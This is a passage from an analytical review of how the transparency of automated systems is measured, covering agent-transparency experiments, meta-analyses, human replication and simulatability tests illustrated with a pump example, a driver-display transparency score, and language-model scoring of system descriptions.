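| Information shown | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected an incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
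| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasoning improved both kinds of decision by a similar amount. The uncertainty information mostly helped people reject bad advice. They did not also reject more good advice, so the information did not simply make them more suspicious.

How much these gains are worth depends on how often the agent is right. If r is the share of recommendations that are correct, H the rate of accepting correct ones and C the rate of rejecting incorrect ones, then the share of good decisions is

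rH + (1 − r)C.

Adding the uncertainty information raises the share of good decisions from 77% to 85% when the agent is right half the time, but only from about 87% to 89% when the agent is right 99% of the time. This comparison assumes that H and C stay the same, which is doubtful because people tend to check a reliable agent less. Even so, the same display can look very useful in one experiment and nearly useless in another because the experimenters chose a different error rate.

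The convoy study is the best evidence against counting items. The basic message recommended a change of route. The second version added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and participants accepted fewer incorrect recommendations. The third version also gave the time of the report, which would count as another item on a checklist, but much of the improvement disappeared. Participants accepted significantly more incorrect recommendations than with the reason alone, and not significantly fewer than with the basic message. Wright and colleagues thought that the time of the report had created ambiguity.

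Wright's earlier study had a similar result in one of its two experiments. Participants used the most fuel with the basic display, the least when reasoning was added, and more again when predictions about resource use were also added. Battery use did not differ significantly between the displays. In the other experiment, none of the additions affected participants' resource use.

Stowers and colleagues found the most correct acceptances with the fullest display, but did not report whether the differences were statistically significant. Their simplest display already included the agent's reasoning, so they did not test the effect of adding it, which was the step that helped most in Mercado's study. Similarly, Skraaning and colleagues argue that SAT research as a whole needs a baseline control condition to test the model's predictions properly.

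In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016), participants watched a robot through an interface and answered questions about it whenever the simulation paused. This technique, SAGAT, tests people's awareness against the facts rather than relying on their own ratings. According to Bhaskara, the displays did not differ in how well participants knew the robot's current status. Participants understood its reasoning and predicted its outcomes best when the display included predicted outcomes, but adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. Workload did not differ between displays.

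The size of these effects is uncertain because of an apparent error in a later report. Skraaning and colleagues call the 2016 effects on situation awareness small and give them as "η2 = 0.6–0.7". Eta squared is the share of the total variation in a measure that an experimental factor accounts for:

η² = (sum of squares for the factor) / (total sum of squares).

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. A value of 0.6 would mean that the display accounted for 60% of the variation in participants' answers, which would be a very large effect. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, but even 0.06 to 0.07 would be medium. The number and the description cannot both be right, so neither is a reliable guide to how much the displays helped.

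The model's developers are more positive about the evidence. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers the squad robot and an agent for managing teams of vehicles, reports that people and agents performed better together as transparency increased, and that people's trust became better calibrated. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports that the displays again affected situation awareness and trust, but not workload or perceived usability. Skraaning and colleagues agree that the evidence is strongest for task performance and trust, but consider it too inconsistent to validate the model. The individual experiments support the narrower claim that seeing an agent's reasoning often helps people judge its advice, and that the value of any further information depends on what that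 information is.

### What the reviews and meta-analyses found

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers more than the SAT experiments. They searched for studies published between 2000 and the start of 2021, screened 1,575 articles after removing duplicates, read 59 in full and kept 17. They saw an overall trend towards a benefit, which depended on what the operator had to do:

- In six studies, participants responded to an agent's proposals. Most of the evidence for more accurate decisions comes from this group.
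- In five, they supervised the automation and could take over. Here too the reviewers found promising effects on awareness and performance, without extra workload.
- In six, they only monitored it. The benefits were less consistent.

The weaker results for monitoring may partly reflect what experimenters could measure. When participants cannot intervene, experimenters have to measure their performance on secondary tasks, such as spotting threats in the surroundings. Understanding a robot's reasoning better does not necessarily help with those tasks.

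The reviewers summarised each result as an improvement, no effect or a decline. This shows the direction of the evidence but not the size of the benefit, and a study with 10 participants can count as much as one with 176. Only four of the 17 studies, including the one with nuclear crews, used subject matter experts. Twelve used students or other non-experts, who may need explanations that trained operators do not. The review also left out technical reports, where disappointing results may be more common.

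Meta-analyses go further by pooling effect sizes, and two of them appear to disagree. Later researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) as evidence that people use more transparent automation more accurately, without taking longer or feeling a higher workload. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies.

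The disagreement may come from the outcomes they pooled. Accurate use of automation means accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Task performance is broader and can include fuel consumption, speed or the number of targets found. Mercado's participants clearly got better at using the agent's advice, while Wright's route planners improved on fuel but not on battery charge. An analyst who pools only decisions about advice will tend to find a more consistent benefit than one who pools every kind of performance.

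The average also depends on which studies and comparisons an analyst chooses. Comparing the simplest display with the fullest in each experiment would set a bare plan against a full explanation in Mercado's study, but would compare two displays that both include reasoning in Stowers's. Pooling only the first two nuclear experiments would give a higher average than pooling all three.

Rajabiyazdi's result is also compatible with a nonzero average effect. When true effects vary between studies, the uncertainty about their average depends on that variation and on the number of studies. In an invented example, ten equally precise experiments show an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, with a spread of 0.7 around it. The standard error of the average is 0.7/√10, or about 0.22, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. The interval includes zero, so a moderate average benefit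 could go undetected among ten studies this inconsistent.

Rajabiyazdi considers the inconsistency itself important. According to the summary of her talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human–computer interaction group, there is little evidence that transparency is a generalisable principle, and different ways of implementing it have led to contradictory results even in similar contexts. This is a serious problem for attribute scores, because a designer wants to know whether her display will help her operators, and she could not learn that from a positive average across other people's displays.

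### More recent experiments

Recent work on managing uninhabited vehicles has mostly supported the claim that transparency improves accuracy. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice at two levels of transparency. With the higher level, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported lower workload and more trust. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants also got feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not make them more accurate.

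If the right amount of information varies from person to person, operators might do better by choosing the amount themselves. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. They found that more transparency improved accuracy, but that letting people choose the level was no better than fixing it. One possible reason is that an operator has to suspect a gap in her understanding before she asks for more information. For example, a pump operator who believes that only high temperature causes trips has no reason to call up the pressure reading.

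*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments with 208 and 163 participants. As the title indicates, people's use of the automation depended on its error type and reliability as well as its transparency. A transparency score for the display alone leaves out error type and reliability.

The most striking negative result comes from a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues. In it, 24 qualified Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, performed four cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer. An automated system took over tasks when it estimated that the pilot's workload was too high, and gave them back when it estimated that the workload was too low. In half of the 10-minute sessions the system suggested each change and the pilot decided, and in the other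 half it made the change itself. The "transparent" version had an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the system's thresholds, while the "opaque" version had only the switches for automating each task.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent panel increased workload (η² = 0.35), reduced situation awareness (η² = 0.29) and had no significant effect on trust. The first two effects are large by the usual rule of thumb, and they go against the prediction. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency on demand.

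However, the averages in the same report do not fit this conclusion well. For the workload analysis, the researchers reversed the sign of each performance score so that a higher number always meant more workload. The scores below have their original signs restored and are averaged across the two handoff methods.

| Measure (higher is better) | Opaque | Transparent | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
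| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| System monitoring | 65.2 | 67.5 | 0.46 |
| Projection (SAGAT) | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Partial η² compares the effect with the variation left after the other factors in the experiment are accounted for. The first two measures are the only workload measures on which the displays differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. Both favour the transparent panel, as does projection, the ability to say what will happen next. Only comprehension favours the opaque version. The pilots rated their workload almost the same with either display, at an average of about 61 out of 100.

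The table or the written conclusion may contain an error, or the researchers may have lost the direction of the difference when they combined several measures into statistical components for their overall tests. A component can show that two conditions differ without showing which is better. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence that transparency harms performance.

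Even without this problem, the panel would be an odd test of an attribute list. It showed an estimate of the pilot's own workload, which belongs to the "human state" part of Lyons's list and appears on none of the other lists. It also let pilots change how the system made some of its decisions, which is control rather than transparency. A designer therefore could not tell from the result whether explaining the automation's rule had helped or hurt.

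### What performance can prove about transparency

A high attribute score predicts good performance only if the attribute list contains the information that matters, the operator finds and understands that information on the display, and the task calls for it. If performance does not improve, a failure at any of these steps could be the reason.

For example, suppose an experimenter tests the pump function by giving one group of operators Display A and another Display B, and finds no difference in how they respond to trips. If every trip came from high temperature, the task was the problem, because Display A already shows the temperature. If the trips included State 4, in which pressure and flow are both low, but Display B printed the rule for that state in tiny type, the layout was the problem. And if Display B scored higher on the experimenter's list because it had a longer statement of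 purpose, the measure was the problem, because it gave credit for something operators had no use for.

An improvement is ambiguous too, because Display B's pressure and flow readings are useful even to an operator who doesn't understand the automation. She might see the flow falling and act before the pump trips without thinking about the automatic function. Her performance would improve because she knows more about the plant. Mercado's study has the same problem. The agent's reasoning included facts about each vehicle's speed and capabilities, which would help anyone choose between the plans, even someone who ignored the agent.

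An improvement in performance also doesn't show which list is right. In all 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the experimenters compared less transparency with more along a continuum. A fuller display will usually score higher on several lists, so better performance with it supports them all about equally. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested whether an operator short of time can do without the agent's reasoning, and an experiment that only adds levels in order cannot test this.

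A better experiment would vary one kind of information at a time. For the pump, the experimenter could add a third display with all three signals but no rule. If operators do as well with it as with Display B, the benefit comes from the plant readings, or from a rule they already knew or had worked out. If they do better with Display B in State 4 but not in trips from high temperature, the rule itself is probably helping. The experimenter should also ask operators what they expect the function to do and why. Bhaskara found that the studies she reviewed had not directly tested whether transparency improved operators' mental models, although the case for transparency rests on the assumption that it does.

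## Testing whether people can replicate the system's behaviour

A replication test directly checks whether people know what a system will do. The tester gives a participant the information being assessed, such as a display, a manual or an explanation of an earlier decision, and describes situations the system could face. The participant says what the system would do in each situation, and the score is the share of correct answers.

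Machine learning researchers call a person's ability to replicate a system's behaviour simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, defined it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation.

Testers can set participants different tasks. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict how the output would change if part of the input were different. Participants can also be asked to build a rule or program that does what the system does. The tester then runs both on the same inputs. This is the hardest task, because the rule or program must produce an output for every input, including those nobody thought to test.

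For a forward question about the pump function, the participant sees the three readings and predicts whether the pump will trip. A counterfactual question might be: "Flow is low and the pump is running. Would it keep running if the pressure fell too?" The participant builds a working equivalent by writing down the rule.

### Scores for the two pump displays

Suppose the tester lets participants study either Display A or Display B. She then hands them a card with all three readings for each of the eight states, and gives every state equal weight. She covers the trip lamp because it would reveal the answer.

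A participant who has studied Display A concludes that the pump trips only when the temperature is high. He is right in seven states out of eight, or 87.5%, and wrong in State 4, where pressure and flow are both low. A participant who has studied Display B and applies its rule scores 100%. (An average weighted by how often each state occurs in a running plant would look very different.)

This participant missed one of the two causes of a trip, even though his score of 87.5% suggests a good understanding of the function. The table compares him with people who know even less about the function.

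| How the participant answers | States right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 4 of 8 on average | 50% |
| always answers "trips" | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| expects a trip whenever any reading is abnormal | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| expects a trip only at high temperature (Display A) | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| applies the rule (Display B) | 8 of 8 | 100% |

Counterfactual questions separate the displays more clearly. Twelve pairs of states differ in a single input. States 2 and 4, for example, differ only in pressure. For each pair, the tester can ask whether changing that input would change what the pump does. If the reader of Display A sticks to his temperature rule, he gets nine pairs right, or 75%. He doesn't expect falling pressure to stop the pump when flow is already low, or falling flow to stop it when pressure is already low. He also believes that cooling would keep the pump running when pressure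 and flow are both low, although it would trip anyway, and an operator could easily act on that mistake.

If the reader of Display A writes his rule down, the tester can see what is missing without asking him anything else. Prediction questions narrow down the possible rules more slowly. Three yes/no inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 rules, and each correct answer about a new state halves the number that fit. After seven correct answers, two rules are still possible, which for this reader are the real rule and his own.

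The card also affects what the test measures. On Display A alone, States 1 to 4 look identical, so even an operator who knows the rule cannot score above 87.5%. With the card, his training lets him score 100%. Testers should therefore use the card to measure operators' mental models, and show only the display to predict how operators would do in the control room.

### Why a test needs a control group and new cases

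A participant who has never seen either display might guess that any abnormal reading stops the pump, and score 75%. Display A adds 12.5 percentage points to that score and Display B adds 25, whereas they add 37.5 and 50 to the score expected from tossing a coin. The tester can find out which baseline is realistic only by testing people without the information.

She can put these people in a separate group, or test the same people before and after they get the information. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the before-and-after design for language models. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, first without an explanation and then with one. Testing the same people twice removes differences in skill between groups, so the tester needs fewer people. But people may also do better the second time because they have had practice. In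 *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), where people worked through decision trees by hand, mean response times differed by around two seconds between the first quiz and the last. A tester could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the information.

The test cases have to be new, because a participant who has already seen State 4 trip the pump only needs to remember it. Explanations can also reveal the answer, since some include the system's predicted output and a participant who gets one with the test case can read it off. Despite this risk, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives its predictor, a trained model, explanations for the unseen cases as well.

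New cases also have to be different enough from the old ones. If an operator saw every state except State 4 in training, the temperature rule would be right each time. If the tester then drew four of the eight states at random, she would leave out State 4 half the time, and in those tests readers of both displays would score 100%.

### Predicting what a statistical model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on simulatability, with 3,800 participants in all. They used a model simple enough to display on the screen. In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

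The researchers randomly assigned people to a model with two features or eight, and either showed its weights (a "clear" model) or hid them (a "black box"). A fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same rounded predictions, so they differed only in what they could see of the model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for twelve new ones before they saw its prediction. If m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess at it, the simulation error is

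|m − u|.

People with the clear two-feature model had the smallest errors, as the researchers had predicted. People with the clear eight-feature model had the largest, so they did worse than people who could not see any weights. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but they found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median.

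An assessor with an attribute list would give the clear eight-feature model full marks for inner workings. Yet participants who were shown its complete mechanism could not replicate its behaviour well, probably because few people can multiply and add eight numbers in their heads. They may also have stopped looking for the simpler patterns that the other groups picked up from the practice examples.

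Being able to predict the model did not help people make better decisions about when to follow it. People with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although they would have done better to follow it. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual apartments, so the weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. This is a serious limitation of the replication score for an operator who has to catch the automation's errors, because the score measures only how well she can predict what the system will do,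 and she also has to judge whether it is right.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested explanations of two models too complex to print. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Together they completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers.

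In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

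Hase and Bansal also guarded against participants scoring well without knowing anything about the model, a risk that a pump tester might overlook. A participant asked to predict how a model will classify a film review can judge for himself whether the review is positive, and the model's answer will usually match his. The researchers therefore chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces the accuracy of this strategy to 50%. An experienced pump operator could similarly predict a trip whenever she would have stopped the pump herself. To rule this out, the tester needs cases where the function and a sensible operator would disagree.

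They also required participants to answer every question. If participants could skip questions, a method whose explanations cover only a few cases could look very good on those few.

Before they saw any explanations, participants already predicted the review model correctly 62.7% of the time and the income model 70.7% of the time. Of the five explanation methods, two produced a statistically significant gain:

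- LIME, which lists the features that pushed a prediction up or down and by how much, raised accuracy on the income model by 11.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20.
- The prototype method, which shows a similar known case, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18.

Even these gains are uncertain. The researchers made 20 comparisons in their main analysis, grouping the answers once by type of data and once by type of test. About one of these would reach the usual 5% threshold by luck even if no method worked. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but no group went through both rounds without explanations, so some of it may come from practice or from a second look at the examples. Participants also could not look back at the examples while predicting, so some found it hard to remember what they had learned,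 a problem that an operator with a display in front of her doesn't have.

One failure in the counterfactual test resembles the mistake people make with Display A. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, and the model rated it negative. After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 answers right. The explanation indicated that the word was enough for a positive rating, but not what would happen without it. In Display A, high temperature is likewise sufficient for a trip, but the reader wrongly takes it to be necessary.

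### Predicting a language model's answers

Language models can explain their own answers, but these explanations may not describe how the model really reached them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether the explanations still help people predict a model's answers. They showed 28 volunteers yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. The volunteers had to say what the model would answer, even if they disagreed with it. In one phase they saw only the original question and answer, and in the other they also saw the model's explanation.

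Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The table shows the results for each kind of follow-up question, which had 100 questions each.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
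| reverses an assumption in the original | 36% | 40% |
| replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. The overall gain is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, and each of the two averages would have a standard error of nearly two percentage points if the answers were independent. Hong and Roth themselves call the human gains modest and uneven, and note that the sample was small. GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, so newer models' explanations might do better or worse.

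The choice of questions affected people's accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how the researchers had changed the original question. When the researchers reversed an assumption, people did worse than chance, which suggests that they were applying a rule of thumb that failed on those questions. A common rule was to expect the same answer as before. This works well when the new question is nearly the same as the original, so explanations can then add little.

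Participants' written reasons show that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Participants remained unsure when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

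An explanation that covers one decision well may be little use for the next, so designers should include the conditions under which the system would have acted differently. On the pump display, an operator can learn more about future trips from "tripped because pressure and flow were both low" than from "tripped because flow was low", although both could be true of the same trip.

More detail may not help people predict a system. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated the long reasoning traces of the model R1 as less predictable, less comprehensible and more mentally demanding than summaries or after-the-fact explanations of them. These ratings don't prove that people would predict the model less accurately from the full traces.

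### Scoring understanding together with effort

A driver may have only a few seconds to work out what a partly automated car is doing. Liu, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, therefore developed a score that combines correct understanding with the effort it takes. *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface* (Liu, 2024) calls this combination functional transparency, to distinguish it from the amount of information on a display.

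The participant looks at a car's display and says whether he understands it. If he says yes, he answers five questions:

- Is the assistance system controlling the car's speed and distance?
- Is it steering?
- Has it detected the vehicle in front?
- Has it detected the lane markings?
- Can he activate the assistance that does both the steering and the speed control?

Actual understandability, AU, is the share of correct answers. TNPU is the time he needed before saying whether he understood the display, and TNPU_max is the maximum for that time. The score is

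T = AU × (1 − TNPU / TNPU_max),

or 0 if he says that he doesn't understand. For example, with a maximum of 20 seconds, someone who takes 6 seconds and answers everything correctly scores 1 × (1 − 6/20) = 0.70.

Liu, Figalová and Bengler (2022), in *Transparency Assessment on Level 2 Automated Vehicle HMIs*, tried the method in an online survey with displays from three carmakers. Level 2 means that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The average scores were:

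| Display | Experienced users | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Tesla | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| VW | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Average scores did not differ significantly between the displays. Experienced users scored significantly higher than novices with the BMW and VW displays, but not with the Tesla display. The score was therefore better at distinguishing experienced users from novices than at distinguishing between displays. The three displays may be about equally transparent, but a designer choosing between them would have learned little from the averages.

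Participants also reported which icons they had used, and these reports were more informative than the overall score. Liu describes an icon on one brand's display that lights up when adaptive cruise control is on, and stays lit when the car also starts to steer. Some participants thought it meant the full assistance was active, while others thought they had failed to activate it and were still in cruise control. A designer can use such reports to fix the icon without knowing the score.

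The formula makes some questionable trade-offs. Someone who takes 2 seconds and gets four out of five answers right scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is higher than the 0.70 scored by the person who took 6 seconds and got everything right. If the faster person's one mistake was thinking the car was steering, he is the more dangerous driver. Someone who takes the maximum time and answers everything correctly scores 0, the same as someone who admits he understands nothing.

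The score also has no correction for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a participant who immediately claims to understand and then guesses will average about 0.5, which is higher than the average of any group in the survey. Reporting understanding and time separately would avoid these problems, and a tester could still set a limit for each.

Most of the questions are about what the system is doing now, so the method measures only part of what a replication test would. But knowing the current state can be critical. In Liu's driving simulator study, some participants believed the assistance was active when it was only on standby, so nobody was steering and the car drifted far from the centre of its lane.

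Effort is hard to measure by response time during driving, so Liu and colleagues also tried physiological measures with three displays designed to be easier or harder to understand. Brain activity, recorded from 12 participants, did not differ significantly between the displays, but heart-rate variability and skin conductance did in a further experiment. The choice of measure may therefore affect which display seems to demand more effort.

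### Who takes the test and which cases they get

A replication score also depends on which participants the tester accepts. Hase and Bansal screened out two participants who did badly on a test of their understanding of the explanations and the procedure. Such screening reduces noise, but the results then apply only to people who can pass the test. In *InterroLang* (2023), a paper on explaining language-processing models through dialogue, four of the six people who took the simulation test were also authors of the paper, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

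*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak automated predictors but misled strong ones. People might not react the same way, but a display that helps students predict a system's behaviour could similarly mislead licensed operators, so a test on students may not show how well the display works for the operators it is meant for.

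The range of cases becomes a bigger problem as a system grows. A tester can ask about all eight states of the pump function, but a function with 30 yes/no inputs has more than a billion states, which would take a participant about 340 years at ten seconds per question. Any practical test of such a system uses a sample, and the score depends on how the tester chooses it. Hong and Roth show how large this effect can be and recommend treating question design as part of the evaluation.

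Some systems are too complex for anyone to replicate. Nobody could predict a language model's long answer word for word, for example, which is one reason testers use yes/no questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test, in which an observer reads an explanation and infers a set of possible answers to a new question. The prediction counts as correct if the model's actual answer is in the set. The set must be much smaller than the set of all possible answers, because an observer who accepted every answer would always be right. Since people can't list every answer they would accept, the researchers check whether the actual answer contains the separate pieces of information the observer expects.

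### Right answers for the wrong reasons, and partial credit

People can predict a system correctly without knowing how it works. An operator could memorise the table of eight pump states and score 100%. But if the pressure sensor stuck at "normal" while pressure and flow were both low, he would wrongly expect a trip. The function would receive only one of the two signals it needs, and the pump would keep running. Someone who knew that the rule applies to the signals, and not directly to the plant, could predict this. The tester can check for this understanding by including a sensor fault among the cases or asking participants for their reasons.

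Hong and Roth point out that an explanation may help people predict a model even if it gives a false account of how the model reached its answer. A high replication score is therefore good evidence that people can anticipate the model in cases like those tested, but poor evidence about how the model works. Predictions based on a false account may fail when conditions change.

Scoring answers as right or wrong also discards information. With the apartments, a guess that missed the model's prediction by $50,000 scored better than one that missed by $500,000. For the pump, the tester could ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose one reader of Display A is certain that the pump won't trip at normal temperature, while another suspects that the display leaves something out and puts the chance at 25%. The tester scores each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability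 and the outcome, which is 1 for a trip and 0 for no trip, so lower scores are better. Over the eight states, the confident reader averages 0.125 and the cautious one about 0.094. Counting right answers would give both of them 87.5%, although the cautious reader is more likely to check the other readings before she acts.

Partial credit requires judgement as well. If an automatic function stops a pump, opens a valve and sounds an alarm, an operator who forgets the alarm has made a smaller mistake than one who forgets the valve. The tester has to decide how much smaller, which is the same weighting problem that attribute scores have.

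### Replicating only what matters for decisions

One reply to the problem of complexity is that operators only need to predict the behaviour that affects their decisions. A function may have 30 inputs, but if the operator would respond to most combinations in the same way, the tester can group them and ask about each group. This makes the test feasible for systems that give operators only limited insight, such as the translucent designs that Skraaning and colleagues had in mind. It also avoids penalising a display for leaving out details that nobody would use.

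The reply works only if the tester knows which decisions operators will have to make, including those in situations that have never occurred. She may need to work through possible failures with operators and engineers before writing the questions. If she leaves out a decision, the score will not cover it.

Restricting the test in this way can also lower a score. Suppose an operator has to cool the system after a high-temperature trip, but restore the supply after a trip from low pressure and low flow. The operator then needs to recognise two causes, and the reader of Display A knows only one. Scored by cause, that reader gets 50% instead of 87.5%. The average over the eight states was much higher because four of the five states that trip the pump involve high temperature.

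## Using a language model in place of the human replicator

Replication tests with people are slow, and each new version of a description needs new participants. A language model can process hundreds of descriptions in an afternoon. Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, used language models to score written descriptions of natural language processing (NLP) systems, such as translators and newsreaders. The scores measure what they call disclosive transparency, which is how fully and clearly a system's makers explain how it works. The method applies to written text, not live displays, although the line of purpose and the printed rule on the pump displays are short texts of this kind.

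### The replication room

Saxon and colleagues treat a description of a system as a message and judge it by what a receiver could rebuild from it. In their thought experiment, a person in a "replication room" receives a description and tries to build another system that does the same thing, using a library that explains every technical term and standard component. The person can only guess if the page is blank, but has everything needed if it contains the complete source code and training steps. Adding more text to that complete description can't make it more transparent.

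The thought experiment separates a description's replicability, meaning how much of the necessary information it contains, from its clarity, meaning how little the person has to know already or look up. A printout of source code would be highly replicable but very unclear to most readers.

Running the replication test with real people would require them to rebuild dozens of systems. Saxon and colleagues therefore used academic papers, which come with a short description (the abstract) and a long one (the full text). They asked how much of the full text a language model could recover from the abstract.

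### The three scores

For the trigram recovery score, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on about 130,000 computer science papers. It learned to generate sentences of a paper from the abstract. A program then looks for trigrams, or runs of three consecutive words, that occur in both the generated text and the real paper. Rare trigrams count for more, because a match on "of the system" means little. If p(t) is the share of all trigrams in the training papers that are trigram t, then its information content is −log p(t), and the score is

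R = (sum of −log p(t) over the paper's trigrams that GPT-2 recovered) / (sum of −log p(t) over all the paper's trigrams).

Information content is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2, and entropy is the average information content. If a very short paper has four trigrams with information contents of 4, 6, 10 and 12 bits, and GPT-2 regenerates the 4-bit and 12-bit trigrams, the score is 16/32, or 0.5.

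Trigram recovery gives no credit for a paraphrase. Sentence affinity is meant to be less literal. It uses BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers such that sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two such lists, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

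The third score, which Saxon and colleagues call both clarity and style-appropriateness, compares two versions of GPT-2. Version A has had extra training on academic papers, and version V has only its original training on general web text. For each word t in the abstract, both versions give a probability based on the words before it. The score is

C = −(sum over all words of log [p(t | A) / p(t | V)]).

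A word that is twice as likely in academic prose lowers the score by one bit, so plainer text scores higher. The score also depends on length, because the formula adds up the words' scores without dividing by the number of words. At an average of −0.5 bits per word, a 200-word abstract scores −100, while a 100-word abstract in the same style scores −50 and looks plainer.

### Agreement with expert ratings

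Saxon and colleagues collected 268 abstracts of system demonstrations from NLP conferences and kept the 55 whose systems might interest a layperson. Four doctoral students in NLP rated each abstract from 1 to 5 on how well it explained the system's task, its function (its components and how they work) and its data. The researchers averaged the four ratings and correlated the averages with the automatic scores.

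| Expert rating | Average correlation between two raters | Correlation with trigram recovery | Correlation with style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.508 (p = 0.001) | 0.150 (p = 0.275) | 0.366 (p = 0.006) |
| Function | 0.319 (p = 0.085) | 0.309 (p = 0.022) | −0.061 (p = 0.656) |
| Data | 0.368 (p = 0.016) | 0.279 (p = 0.039) | −0.030 (p = 0.827) |

This evidence is too weak to support Saxon and colleagues' claim that their scores are a "valid objective proxy" for opinions of transparency. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so trigram recovery accounts for about 10% of the variation in the function ratings and 8% in the data ratings, while style accounts for about 13% in the task ratings. These figures are also imprecise because there were only 55 abstracts. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.309 runs from about 0.05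 to 0.53.

Some of the correlations may be due to chance. Two scores and three ratings make six comparisons, and the commonly used Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. At the resulting threshold of 0.0083, the style result is still significant, but neither trigram result is. Sentence affinity adds three more comparisons, which lower the threshold to 0.0056, and the style result then narrowly misses significance too. The Bonferroni correction is strict and the pattern in the table is plausible, but the pattern needs to be tested again on new abstracts.

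The human ratings are an unreliable standard. Saxon and colleagues call the raters' agreement high because the variance of each abstract's ratings averaged below 0.55 on the five-point scale. But raters who stay near the middle of the scale will have low variance even if they disagree about which abstracts are better. Correlations between raters test for that disagreement directly, and the correlation was not statistically significant for function, the rating closest to what a replicator needs.

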